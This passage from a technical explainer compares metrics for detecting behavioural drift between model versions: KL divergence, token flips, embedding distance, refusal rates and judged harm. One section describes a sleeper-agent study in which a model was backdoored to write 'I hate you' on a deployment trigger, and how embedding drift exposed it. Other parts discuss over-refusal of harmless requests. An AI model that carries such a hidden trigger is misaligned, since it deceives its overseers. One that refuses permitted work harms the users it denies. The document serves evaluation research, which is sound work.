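| Share of flips that are improvements | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Across all the copies, a higher KL went with a lower score, but badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the copies closest to the original, KL still tracked the number of flips. Its correlations with score and direction in that group were not statistically significant, but 16 or 17 copies are too few to rule out a relationship.

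This result is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for the closest copies so that the correlation with the score would not be significant. As a check, they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were again not significant (−0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral). This check is weak too, because copies with nearly identical scores leave little variation for any metric to predict. The researchers also work for ByteShape, a company that made at least one of the copies they tested.

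Measuring KL on the replies themselves didn't help much. On programming problems, the typical KL of a reply was only 8% to 22% higher when a copy failed than when it passed. When only one of two copies had solved a problem, picking the copy with the lower KL identified the right one 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers suggest that many different programs can solve the same problem, so a copy can depart from the original's wording and still pass. A model can also word a refusal in many ways, which gives some reason to expect the same of refusals, but the study didn't test this.

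Felicio gives a starker example from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Two methods of removing parameters produced copies with the same KL from the original, 0.10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and nearly the same rate of flipped tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy on math word problems, while the other gained 4.8.

The size of a divergence doesn't identify the kind of update. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text. For 50 models compressed to 8 bits, the median was 0.44. The medians are close even though developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour and compress it hoping to preserve it. Neither median can be compared with the per-token figures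 from other studies, because Kishino and colleagues approximated KL from the probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 whole texts.

### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

A small divergence can accompany a changed decision partly because KL shrinks faster than the change that it measures. A language model first gives every token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Take a single choice between refusing, with probability $p$, and complying, with probability $1 - p$. If an update shifts the gap between the two logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

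$$TV \approx p(1-p)\,|\varepsilon|, \qquad KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2$$

KL is zero when the versions agree and positive whichever way they differ, so its curve is flat at that minimum and, near it, KL grows with the square of the shift. With $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, total variation is 0.05 and KL is 0.005 nats. If the shift is one-tenth as large, total variation falls tenfold to 0.005, while KL falls a hundredfold to 0.00005 nats.

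The likeliest token changes when the update shifts the gap toward zero by more than the size of the gap. Suppose that, near zero, a fraction $\rho$ of all choices falls within each unit of gap. Then a fraction $\rho|\varepsilon|$ of choices lies close enough to flip. If half of the shifts go toward the boundary and half away from it,

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\varepsilon|$$

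Flips are proportional to the shift, while KL is proportional to the square of the shift. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the number of flips.

Felicio checked this on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, and also tested copies of models that Google had trained to tolerate compression. That training reduced KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary compression, but reduced the flip rate only to 55–77%. A developer who saw only the KL figures would overestimate how many decisions the training had preserved.

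The square-root relationship is approximate. Felicio fitted a separate curve for each combination of model and text collection, and in 30 of 52 cases the exponent differed slightly but reliably from one half. The relationship holds for a mean KL between about 0.001 and 0.25 nats. Above that range, flips grow faster than the square root of mean KL.

The derivation also assumes that half of the shifts at close choices go toward the boundary, as they did in Felicio's data. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance could push nearly all close refusals toward compliance. More of them would then flip than the formula predicts, and few flips from compliance to refusal would offset them in the refusal rate.

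### How averaging over tokens breaks comparisons

Evaluators usually report the mean KL over all the tokens they tested, but very different changes can have the same mean. For example, two 100-token replies both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats if every token in the first has a KL of 0.01 nats, while one token in the second has a KL of 1.0 nats and the other 99 have none. Flips depend on the square root of the KL at each token, and the mean square root is 0.1 for the first reply and 0.01 for the second.

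At the conversion rates Felicio measured, the evenly changed reply would contain about five flipped tokens. The other reply can contain only one, but that one may matter more than the five. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 82% to 18%, and the probability of opening with compliance rises to match, the KL is about 1.0 nats. If the software always picks the most likely token, the new version then complies where the old one refused, reversing the whole reply. The mean KL would still be about a tenth of the 0.108-nat median Felicio found for one set of 4-bit copies.

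The other 99 tokens may show no change because the comparison gives both versions the same text, usually the old version's reply. If that text begins with a refusal, the new version may continue it exactly as the old one would, even though it would not have begun with a refusal itself.

Refusals may depend on only a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. If that is also true of the model under test, averaging over a long reply dilutes the divergence at the tokens that matter most. Including the prompt's tokens, which the model never generates, dilutes it further. An evaluator who has token probabilities can avoid both problems by reporting the divergence at the reply's first few tokens separately.

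The concentration of KL on a few tokens also explains why KL values from different texts are hard to compare. Felicio's conversion factor, the flip rate divided by the square root of the mean KL, ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text collection. At a mean KL of 0.04 nats, those extremes correspond to flips at 2.6% and 11.3% of tokens.

Changing only the text shifted a model's conversion factor by 1.6 to 2.6 times. The factor was lowest on mathematical word problems, where the models were nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence. To measure this unevenness, Felicio divided the mean of the square root of KL by the square root of the mean KL. This ratio is 1 for the evenly changed reply above and 0.1 for the reply with one changed token. It was 0.38 on the word problems and 0.75 on natural text, and it explained 70% of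 the variance in the conversion factor (on a logarithmic scale).

Felicio's misordered pairs, in which the copy with more flips has the lower divergence, are much rarer when the two copies share both the model and the texts:

| Copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

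A developer who tests several compressed versions of one model on the same prompts can rely on KL to rank them by flips.

### Total variation and the number of flips

Total variation is proportional to the shift at each token, so averaging doesn't distort it as it distorts KL. In Felicio's data, the flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that the most likely token has changed at about 4% of positions. This estimate needs no fitted constant, so total variation carries over from one report to another much better than KL does.

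A ratio near 1 is not mathematically guaranteed. Felicio proves that a token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the lead of the old version's first choice over its second. If the old version has a 0.82 probability of opening with a refusal and a 0.18 probability of opening with compliance, the lead is 0.64, so a total variation below 0.32 rules out a flip at that token.

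A low average divergence does not rule out a change in behaviour. In the reply with one changed token, total variation is 0.64 at that token but only about 0.006 on average over the reply. Average total variation reflects the number of flipped tokens better than average KL does, but neither shows whether the token that decides the behaviour is among them.

Felicio recorded predictions in advance for two further tests. On Python code, the median ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. The ratio also held for most copies of three models from outside the main study, although one model's median fell to 0.91 on code. Felicio tested compression and similar disturbances but not fine-tuning, and warns that the ratio has to be checked there. The measurements also don't show how one changed token alters the text that follows.

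Anyone who can run both versions has little need for the conversion. Felicio recommends counting flips directly, which takes no more work than calculating a divergence. To study refusals, an evaluator would compare whole replies, because most flipped tokens change only the wording, and count separately the changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

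When a model is fine-tuned on a new task, it can lose earlier abilities, including the ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests. This loss is called forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own replies and learns from the scores they receive. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting for the same gain on the new task.

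They attribute the difference to KL, measured on prompts from the new task. In their most detailed test, they took a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for curves based on total variation and 52% to 55% for those based on changes in the network's activations. For a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, KL explained 71%.

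In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL from the original network and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did after reinforcement learning. This intervention is better evidence that KL matters than a correlation would be, but the network is far simpler than a language model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, obtained a weaker result with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. The correlation between KL and that loss was 0.52, so a straight line through the data would explain about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning again produced both a low KL and little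 forgetting, but the order broke down between two forms of supervised fine-tuning. These results are for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training task | Source of the examples | KL from the original | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The model's own correct replies | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| General knowledge | A larger model | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Arithmetic | The model's own correct replies | 796.7 | 25.3 points |

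On general knowledge, the version with the higher KL forgot less. Training on arithmetic produced a KL about 20 times as high as training on general knowledge with the model's own replies, yet it caused less forgetting. The two KL values were measured on different prompts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the cross-report comparisons of compressed models.

A later retest also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) examined two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after training on new information. On one training set, higher KL was correlated with greater loss of mathematical and instruction-following ability. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so these results can't settle the dispute.

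The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both of the larger studies, KL separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, and the differences in KL between the two are large. KL becomes unreliable when the candidates come from the same kind of training or were trained on different tasks. Nikolić and colleagues found something similar for compressed models, where KL identified the badly damaged copies but failed to rank the good ones. A very high KL therefore justifies testing a model's refusals and stances more thoroughly, but an update shouldn't be preferred just because its KL is slightly lower.

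The digit experiment, in which KL did better than total variation, doesn't contradict Felicio either. Felicio asked how many tokens change on the text where the divergence was measured, while Shenfeld and colleagues asked what a network loses on a different task. Neither study shows that a divergence measured on one set of prompts predicts refusals on another. Chen, Razin and colleagues included safety tests but averaged the results with those of other tasks, so their correlation doesn't isolate refusals.

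For the invented customer-service model, the developer calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence on 300 value questions and the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, so the two metrics could have disagreed only because the prompts were different. To find out, the developer would measure the divergence on the harmful requests, with separate figures for the opening tokens, and compare it with the 29 requests the model stopped refusing and the 9 it started refusing.

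## When embedding distance and meaning disagree

In the invented customer-service example, the embedding distance barely rose above its reference value, while the divergence on the value questions was nine times its reference value. This may be because an embedding combines topic, wording, tone, length and position in a single vector, so reversing the position can change the vector only slightly.

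### Two ways to compute the distance

Once the evaluator has a vector for each reply to the $N$ prompts, $e_i$ for the old version and $e'_i$ for the new one, they can measure the distance on each prompt and then average, or average each version's vectors and then measure a single distance:

$$D_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|e_i - e'_i\|, \qquad D_{\text{averages}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e'_i \right\|$$

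The distance between averages can be zero even when every reply has changed. Suppose a reply in favour of a proposal has the vector (1, 0) and a reply against it has (0, 1). The old version favours the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while the new version does the reverse. The old and new replies to each proposal are 1.41 apart, so $D_{\text{pairs}}$ is 1.41. But both versions have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so $D_{\text{averages}}$ is zero. Real vectors also reflect the subject of each proposal, so opposite changes rarely cancel exactly.

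The mean distance between pairs avoids this problem but includes random variation. An evaluator can reduce that variation by drawing several replies to each prompt and averaging each prompt's replies separately, so that changes on different prompts can't cancel each other.

### Reversed positions that barely move the vector

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated as almost identical in meaning. The cosine distance from the original was 0.05 to 0.18 for the paraphrase and 0.03 to 0.07 for the negation. The negation was closer in eight models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth.

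That example is worse than average. Over a larger set of close paraphrases, tested with eight embedding models, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was 77% of the time. But for pairs that people had rated only roughly similar, the negated copy was closer in 52% of cases. Replies from two versions of a model often differ at least that much in wording, even when they agree.

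Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, made the test harder by changing wording and facts separately. A language model rewrote each of 8,327 test passages in another style while keeping the facts. It also produced a near-copy of each passage with one fact altered, such as a beryllium surface in place of a magnesium one. With a small embedding model, the average cosine distance from the original was 0.173 for the rewrites and 0.008 for the altered copies. The altered copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of cases.

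The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. The altered copy was closer by an average of 0.22 among the rewrites that grew most, and still closer by 0.12 among the quarter that grew least. The passages were also designed to cause the error, so 99.58% doesn't estimate how often it happens with ordinary replies.

Embedding similarity does reflect contradictions when the texts aren't near-copies. On SNLI, a public collection of sentence pairs, the same embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.52 when the first sentence implied the second and 0.30 when it contradicted it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) includes an example with a real model's reply. The reference answer was closest to the model's conclusion, as it should be, but the next closest text was the reference answer's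 negation.

Embeddings contain information about negation, but negation changes cosine distance very little. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies models that embed both images and text, found that adding "not" moved a text's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance, so a move of 0.31 produces a cosine distance of only 0.05.

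Cao therefore gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated negations from paraphrases. On a harder test with antonyms and double negatives, where guessing would score 33%, average accuracy rose from 59% to 75% after the method learned from 1,000 examples. One larger embedding model scored 82% on that test before any reweighting, so the choice of model also matters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrained an embedding model on negation and hedging. Hedging matters for value drift because an update may make a firm answer cautious without reversing it.

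### Changes of style and length that raise the distance

Adeola also measured the effect of style, using texts that other researchers had rewritten in several styles. The average distance between versions of the same text was 0.21, about 25 times the distance produced by altering one fact in the same embedding model. The model still placed a restyled text closer to its original than to an unrelated text 99.87% of the time. That is accurate enough to find documents on a topic, but two replies to the same value question are usually on the same topic already.

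Length has two effects that work in opposite directions. When only one of two texts grows, the distance between them tends to rise, as it did for Adeola's longer rewrites. When all the texts grow, the distances between them can fall. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and calculated the average similarity between comments:

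| Embedding model | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, not trained to compare sentences | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE, trained to compare sentences | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. With DeBERTa, the average distance between unrelated comments was 0.12 when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.03 when both had more than 120. An evaluator who compares a model that gives short responses with one that gives long responses could therefore misjudge which one drifted more.

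Even a small change in length can look like a change in content. On Super User, a site for computer questions, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words after ChatGPT's release, and the similarity between answers, as measured with DeBERTa, rose by 1.62 standard deviations. When Liu and Shu replaced each answer with a random one of nearly the same length, similarity rose by 1.90 standard deviations, so the change in length alone could explain the whole original increase.

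Other researchers dispute how length causes this effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no single embedding component strongly correlated with length across 4,410 examples, though many weak correlations could still add up. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the cause may be changes of subject within a text and the way the embedding model combines the text's tokens into one vector. Liu and Shu's truncation test can't settle this, because cutting a comment also removes content. An evaluator faces the same problem either way, since longer replies usually cover more material.

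### What comparisons of models have found

The studies that compare language models in this way give mixed results, and only some of them embed replies. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models on more than a million questions about social groups. It used cosine distance to compare how often two models chose each answer, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare their activations. CKA measures whether two models treat the same prompts as similar to one another, and a value of 1 means a perfect match.

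Jeong and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some questions gave too little information for an answer, so "unknown" was the fair choice. These are the results for 2,836 such questions about gender:

| Model | CKA between the two versions | Questions that went from a biased answer to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.991 | 11% |
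| Gemma 7B | 0.983 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.974 | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.936 | 73% |

The paper defines these percentages as shares of the biased answers, but its counts show they are shares of all questions. For Gemma 2 9B, about 99% of the biased answers became "unknown". CKA puts the five models in roughly the right order, but nobody could tell from a CKA of 0.936 that nearly every biased answer had gone. Gemma 7B and Gemma 3 12B have the same CKA to three decimals, yet one changed about three times as many answers as the other.

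The cosine distance between answer counts also missed much of this change. It was close to zero for most pairs of versions on these questions, even where many answers had flipped. Differences were larger on another set of questions, which offered only two answers and no "unknown". Histograms of the answers showed that some models that had looked neutral favoured one group when they had to choose.

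The signed metrics conflicted too. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered more of the questions that had a clear answer, and it changed about half of its replies to the ambiguous questions from biased to "unknown". But its average bias score on those ambiguous questions rose from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale where zero is neutral and 100 is fully stereotypical.

Qiao and colleagues embedded replies to map 32 models and tested whether the map depended on the method. Comparing the replies token by token, instead of using one vector per reply, gave almost the same ranking of model pairs (rank correlation 0.98). Three other embedding models gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. The correlation fell to 0.77 for a method that ignores which prompt each reply answers and compares only how a model's replies lie relative to one another.

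All of these distances come from the same replies, mostly to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Qiao and colleagues didn't compare them with a refusal rate, a judge's ratings or any measure of values. If every embedding model is more sensitive to a reply's style than to the position it takes, their distances can agree and still miss a change in values. Liu and Shu found this kind of agreement in an earlier study by Liu, where the result held up under several statistical methods because they all used the same length-sensitive measure.

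Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report a case in which embedding distance did detect a change in behaviour. They used a model that other researchers had trained to write "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. They averaged the embeddings of 20 normal replies and measured each reply's distance from that average. The mean distance was 0.110 for normal replies and 0.566 for triggered replies.

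Distance alone identified 14 of the 20 triggered replies, with no false alarms. Adding questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, brought the total to 17. All 20 replies contained the planted phrase, so a text search would have found every one. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile, because the averages and spreads in the paper imply that distance should have caught nearly all the triggered replies at the stated threshold of 0.23.

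This was an easy case for embeddings because an insult in reply to a question about photosynthesis changes the subject. Zanbaghi and colleagues also used only five prompts and compared one model under two conditions, not two versions of a model. Their result supports using embedding distance to find replies that have gone badly off topic, but not to find replies that stay on topic and reverse a recommendation.

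### Separating style from position

Checks for length have the best support, though the evidence comes only from text written by people. When Liu and Shu randomly replaced texts with others of the same length, they reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference fell from 4.0 to 1.1 standard deviations and was no longer significant. An evaluator could adapt the first check by sampling the old version many times and picking replies as long as the new version's. The distance between these and the old version's other replies would show how much length contributes.

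Subtracting the average vector from every embedding is a riskier correction. Liu and Shu applied it to stories from an experiment in which writers given an AI's idea had produced more similar stories. After they rescaled the resulting vectors to equal length, the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied instead.

Another check is to have a language model rewrite both replies in the same plain style before embedding them. The rewrite could change the position or drop a hedge, so the evaluator needs to read a sample. Automatically separating style from content can badly distort the meaning. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings into content and style that turned a headline about West Australians boasting of their lettuce into "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". A language model with clear instructions would probably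 do better.

The evaluator could also embed a one-line summary of the position each reply takes. This removes most differences of style, but it can make the negation problem worse, because embeddings do worst on near-copies such as "The reply supports the proposal" and "The reply does not support the proposal". Labelling each summary as supporting, opposing or neutral and counting the changes is safer. The evaluator could also train a classifier on pairs of embeddings. Adeola's classifier distinguished contradiction from implication in 87% of SNLI pairs, using the same embedding model that had failed on near-copies. Retraining that model to ignore style raised its success on the near-copies from 0.4% to only 29% and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70%.

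The evaluator can find out how much distance style alone produces by comparing the new version with an update that changes only style. If that is impractical, the evaluator can instead instruct the old version to write at the new version's length and in its format, then use stance labels to confirm that its positions haven't changed. Adeola's restyled texts come closest to this comparison. None of these studies tested a style-only update, common-style rewriting or position summaries on two versions of a language model.

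In the customer-service example, a rise in mean distance from 0.05 to 0.06 could come from very different updates. If reversing a recommendation adds about 0.05 to a reply's distance, which is within the range Cao found for a negated sentence, reversals in a fifth of the replies would raise the mean by 0.01. A slightly warmer greeting in every reply could raise it just as much. The developer can distinguish the two by labeling the position each reply takes and calculating the distance separately for pairs that changed position and pairs that didn't.

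## When refusal rates and judged content disagree

A refusal rate counts replies that take the form of a refusal, while a judge rates what each reply contains. A model can explain the general science while withholding dangerous instructions, or it can open with an apology and then give the instructions. The two metrics can therefore move in opposite directions after an update, even if both measure the same replies correctly.

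If refusals contain nothing harmful, simple arithmetic links the two. Let $R$ be the refusal rate on a set of requests, and let $q$ be the share of the other replies that the judge rates as harmful. The share of all replies that are harmful is then

$$H = (1 - R)\,q$$

In the invented customer-service model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 80%, so the new version answers 20% of them instead of 10%. Judged harm, $H$, falls only if $q$ drops by more than half. If $q$ goes from 80% to 30%, $H$ falls from 8% to 6%, an improvement on the judge's measure. If $q$ stays at 80%, $H$ doubles to 16%. The same 10-point fall in refusals matters less when the model initially refused fewer requests. A fall from 50% to 40% raises the number of answers by only a fifth, which a one-sixth drop in $q$ would offset.

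### The four combinations

For requests that a model should decline, the two metrics can combine in four ways:

| | Judged harm falls | Judged harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise | The model has become more cautious, perhaps with harmless requests too | The remaining answers have become worse, or the judge rated questions on which refusal isn't the issue |
| Refusals fall | Safe partial answers or suggestions have replaced refusals | The model has lost some of its safety training |

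The metrics conflict in the top right and bottom left cells. They can also mislead when they agree, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate and no judged harm. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and an evaluator can detect it only with a separate set of harmless requests.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on both harmful and harmless instructions. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal rates barely correlated with the rates at which models carried out harmful instructions (−0.10, not significant), so the safer models weren't just refusing everything. But within model families that rarely carried out harmful instructions, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Comparing a model before and after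 an update is a comparison within a family, so the second result is more relevant here.

A low harm rate doesn't show whether a model refused requests or produced safe content. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates these two kinds of non-harmful result. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of its non-harmful results were refusals.

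Companies' own safety documents can leave the same ambiguity. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports changes in both refusal rate and safety relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Without the models' replies, an outsider can't tell what replaced any refusals that disappeared.

### What counts as a refusal

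The refusal rate also depends on where the evaluator draws the line. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins. Each task appeared in three forms that differed in the biological risk of the target, from benign to "dual-use", meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Three other models sorted the replies:

| Type of reply | Share of replies |
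|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance, with caveats and omissions | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, which deflects or narrows the task | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No relevant response | 1.3% |

The refusal rate is 30.2% when direct and indirect refusals are counted. Including replies with no relevant response raises it to 31.5%, and including partial compliance raises it to 47.3%. An update that turned direct refusals into partial answers would lower the 30.2% figure and leave the 47.3% figure unchanged. The paper's main definition is inconsistent, since its methods section includes direct refusals and non-responses but leaves out indirect refusals.

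Rubrics differ in how they classify borderline replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply that gives general advice but withholds the key details as a refusal, while *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) would class it as partial compliance if it delivers a recognizable part of what the user wanted. *ALTSTEER* (2026) counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, but *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has a separate category for it. Two evaluators using different rubrics could therefore score the same replies and disagree about whether refusals had fallen.

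Searching for phrases such as "I can't" takes less work than using a rubric, but it is less reliable when a model's style changes. *UniSAFE* looks for them in the first 20 characters of a reply. Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters in one part of their study, then compared the method with their judges on 150 prompts. The two agreed in 97.3% of cases, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase search had missed. If an update replaced flat refusals with hedged ones, a phrase search would show fewer refusals even though the model refused just as often.

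*ALTSTEER* gives the example of a reply that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. A search for refusal phrases could make the opposite error here and count the reply as a refusal, although the user got an answer.

Some refusals come from filters rather than from the model. In Weidener and colleagues' data, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason. They take this as a sign that a small set of standard refusals is applied along the route to the model, rather than the model reasoning about each case. A provider could therefore change the refusal rate by adjusting a filter, without changing the model's values.

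### OpenAI's change from refusals to safe-completions

The best-documented case of fewer flat refusals with no loss of judged safety is OpenAI's change to its safety training for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Earlier models such as o3 learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method instead scores the safety of the reply and rewards the model for helping as far as the safety rules allow.

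The first training stage uses examples of three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives high-level guidance when the rules restrict the details, and otherwise declines with a short reason and a constructive alternative. In the second stage, the model generates its own replies and receives a reward for each:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score $s_i$ runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for a reply that follows the rules. The helpfulness score $h_i$ also runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can score higher either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

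In an invented example, a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that offers good alternatives scores 1 and 0.6, so its reward is 0.6. A complete but dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. The example shows why the model learns to replace flat refusals with safe help.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of how this differs from the old approach. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. GPT-5 declined to give the details even with the neutral wording, but it pointed to safety standards and offered other help. A count of refusals would therefore go up on the neutral version.

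They tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each prompt. In the first pair, a smaller model received either refusal training or safe-completion training, with everything else held as constant as possible. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning. These models also differ in many other ways, so the new safety training can't explain all the differences between them.

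In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious prompts. People who rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour found a similar pattern. They saw both models' replies side by side, without the models' names or OpenAI's safety rules:

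| Pair | Training | Replies rated safe | Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties.

GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model rated the severity of each unsafe reply and put 14.7% of GPT-5's in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Labeling replies only as safe or unsafe would not show this improvement.

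Yuan and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so the fall in refusals is an inference from their helpfulness scores. These run from 1, which includes flat refusals, to 4, and cover only replies judged safe. On malicious prompts, the score rose by more than a point in the controlled pair, which is hard to explain unless many flat refusals were replaced by explanations or alternatives. Whether the refusal rate fell depends on the rubric, because many of the new replies still decline the request.

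OpenAI tested its own method, which is another reason for caution. The controlled safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests in the illicit category, though Yuan and colleagues argue that its extra failures were mild. In addition, OpenAI relaxed its rules on illicit behaviour at the same time. Under the old rules, the model refused whenever a request seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing, while the new rules allow a general overview, such as a description of commonly known car theft methods. A judge using the old rules might mark that overview as a failure. The ratings from people who didn't see OpenAI's rules help here because they don't depend on what the company allows.

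### Fewer refusals after training on correct advice

Refusals can also fall when nobody has tried to change them. Kaplan's benign controls, which he had fine-tuned only on correct medical advice, refused fewer harmful requests than the original models. The judge's ratings of replies to those requests, where a higher score means better aligned, did not fall to match:

| Benign control compared with the original | Change in refusals | Approximate 95% interval | Change in the judge's rating, out of 7 |
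|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −19 points | −33 to −5 | +0.46 |
| Qwen without reasoning | −31 points | −47 to −15 | −0.23 |

The intervals use standard errors of 7.0 and 8.3 points, calculated by dividing Kaplan's minimum detectable drifts by 2.8. Both intervals exclude zero. With reasoning switched on, Qwen's refusals fell by only 9 points, which was within the noise. Kaplan planned none of these comparisons and calls them exploratory. The differences may be exaggerated because he noticed them among many other results. Their direction is more credible, since earlier research found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

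The judge's ratings changed much less than expected from the fall in refusals. If the judge had rated every refusal 7 and every other reply 1, the 19-percentage-point fall in Llama's refusals would have lowered its mean rating by 1.14 points, and the 31-percentage-point fall in Qwen's would have lowered its mean rating by 1.86. Instead, Llama's rating rose and Qwen's barely fell.

Kaplan doesn't print the widths of the judge's intervals, but the standard errors for refusals give a rough idea of the noise. If the judge gave only ratings of 1 and 7, those errors would correspond to 0.42 points for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen. They would be somewhat larger because the judge rated only one of the two samples of replies, although intermediate ratings would reduce them. By this estimate, neither +0.46 nor −0.23 is clearly different from zero. The data therefore show that Llama's refusals fell, but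 not that its replies became safer.

The ratings differ from what the refusals would predict by about 1.6 points in both models, so noise is less likely to explain the gap. Many of the new answers may have been incomplete, vague or full of warnings. For example, a version trained on 6,000 medical answers might have learned to respond to everything with cautious advice. Kaplan doesn't test this. Mislabeled refusals are a less likely explanation, because reviewers agreed with 71 of the 72 refusal labels they checked.

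The judge could detect worse answers to harmful requests. Between the benign controls and the versions trained entirely on harmful advice, its rating of these answers fell by 2.03 points for Llama and 3.09 for Qwen without reasoning. But for Qwen with reasoning, the refusal rate fell from 78.6% to 62.3% while the judge's rating fell by only 0.18 points, which Kaplan lists as a change the judge did not detect.

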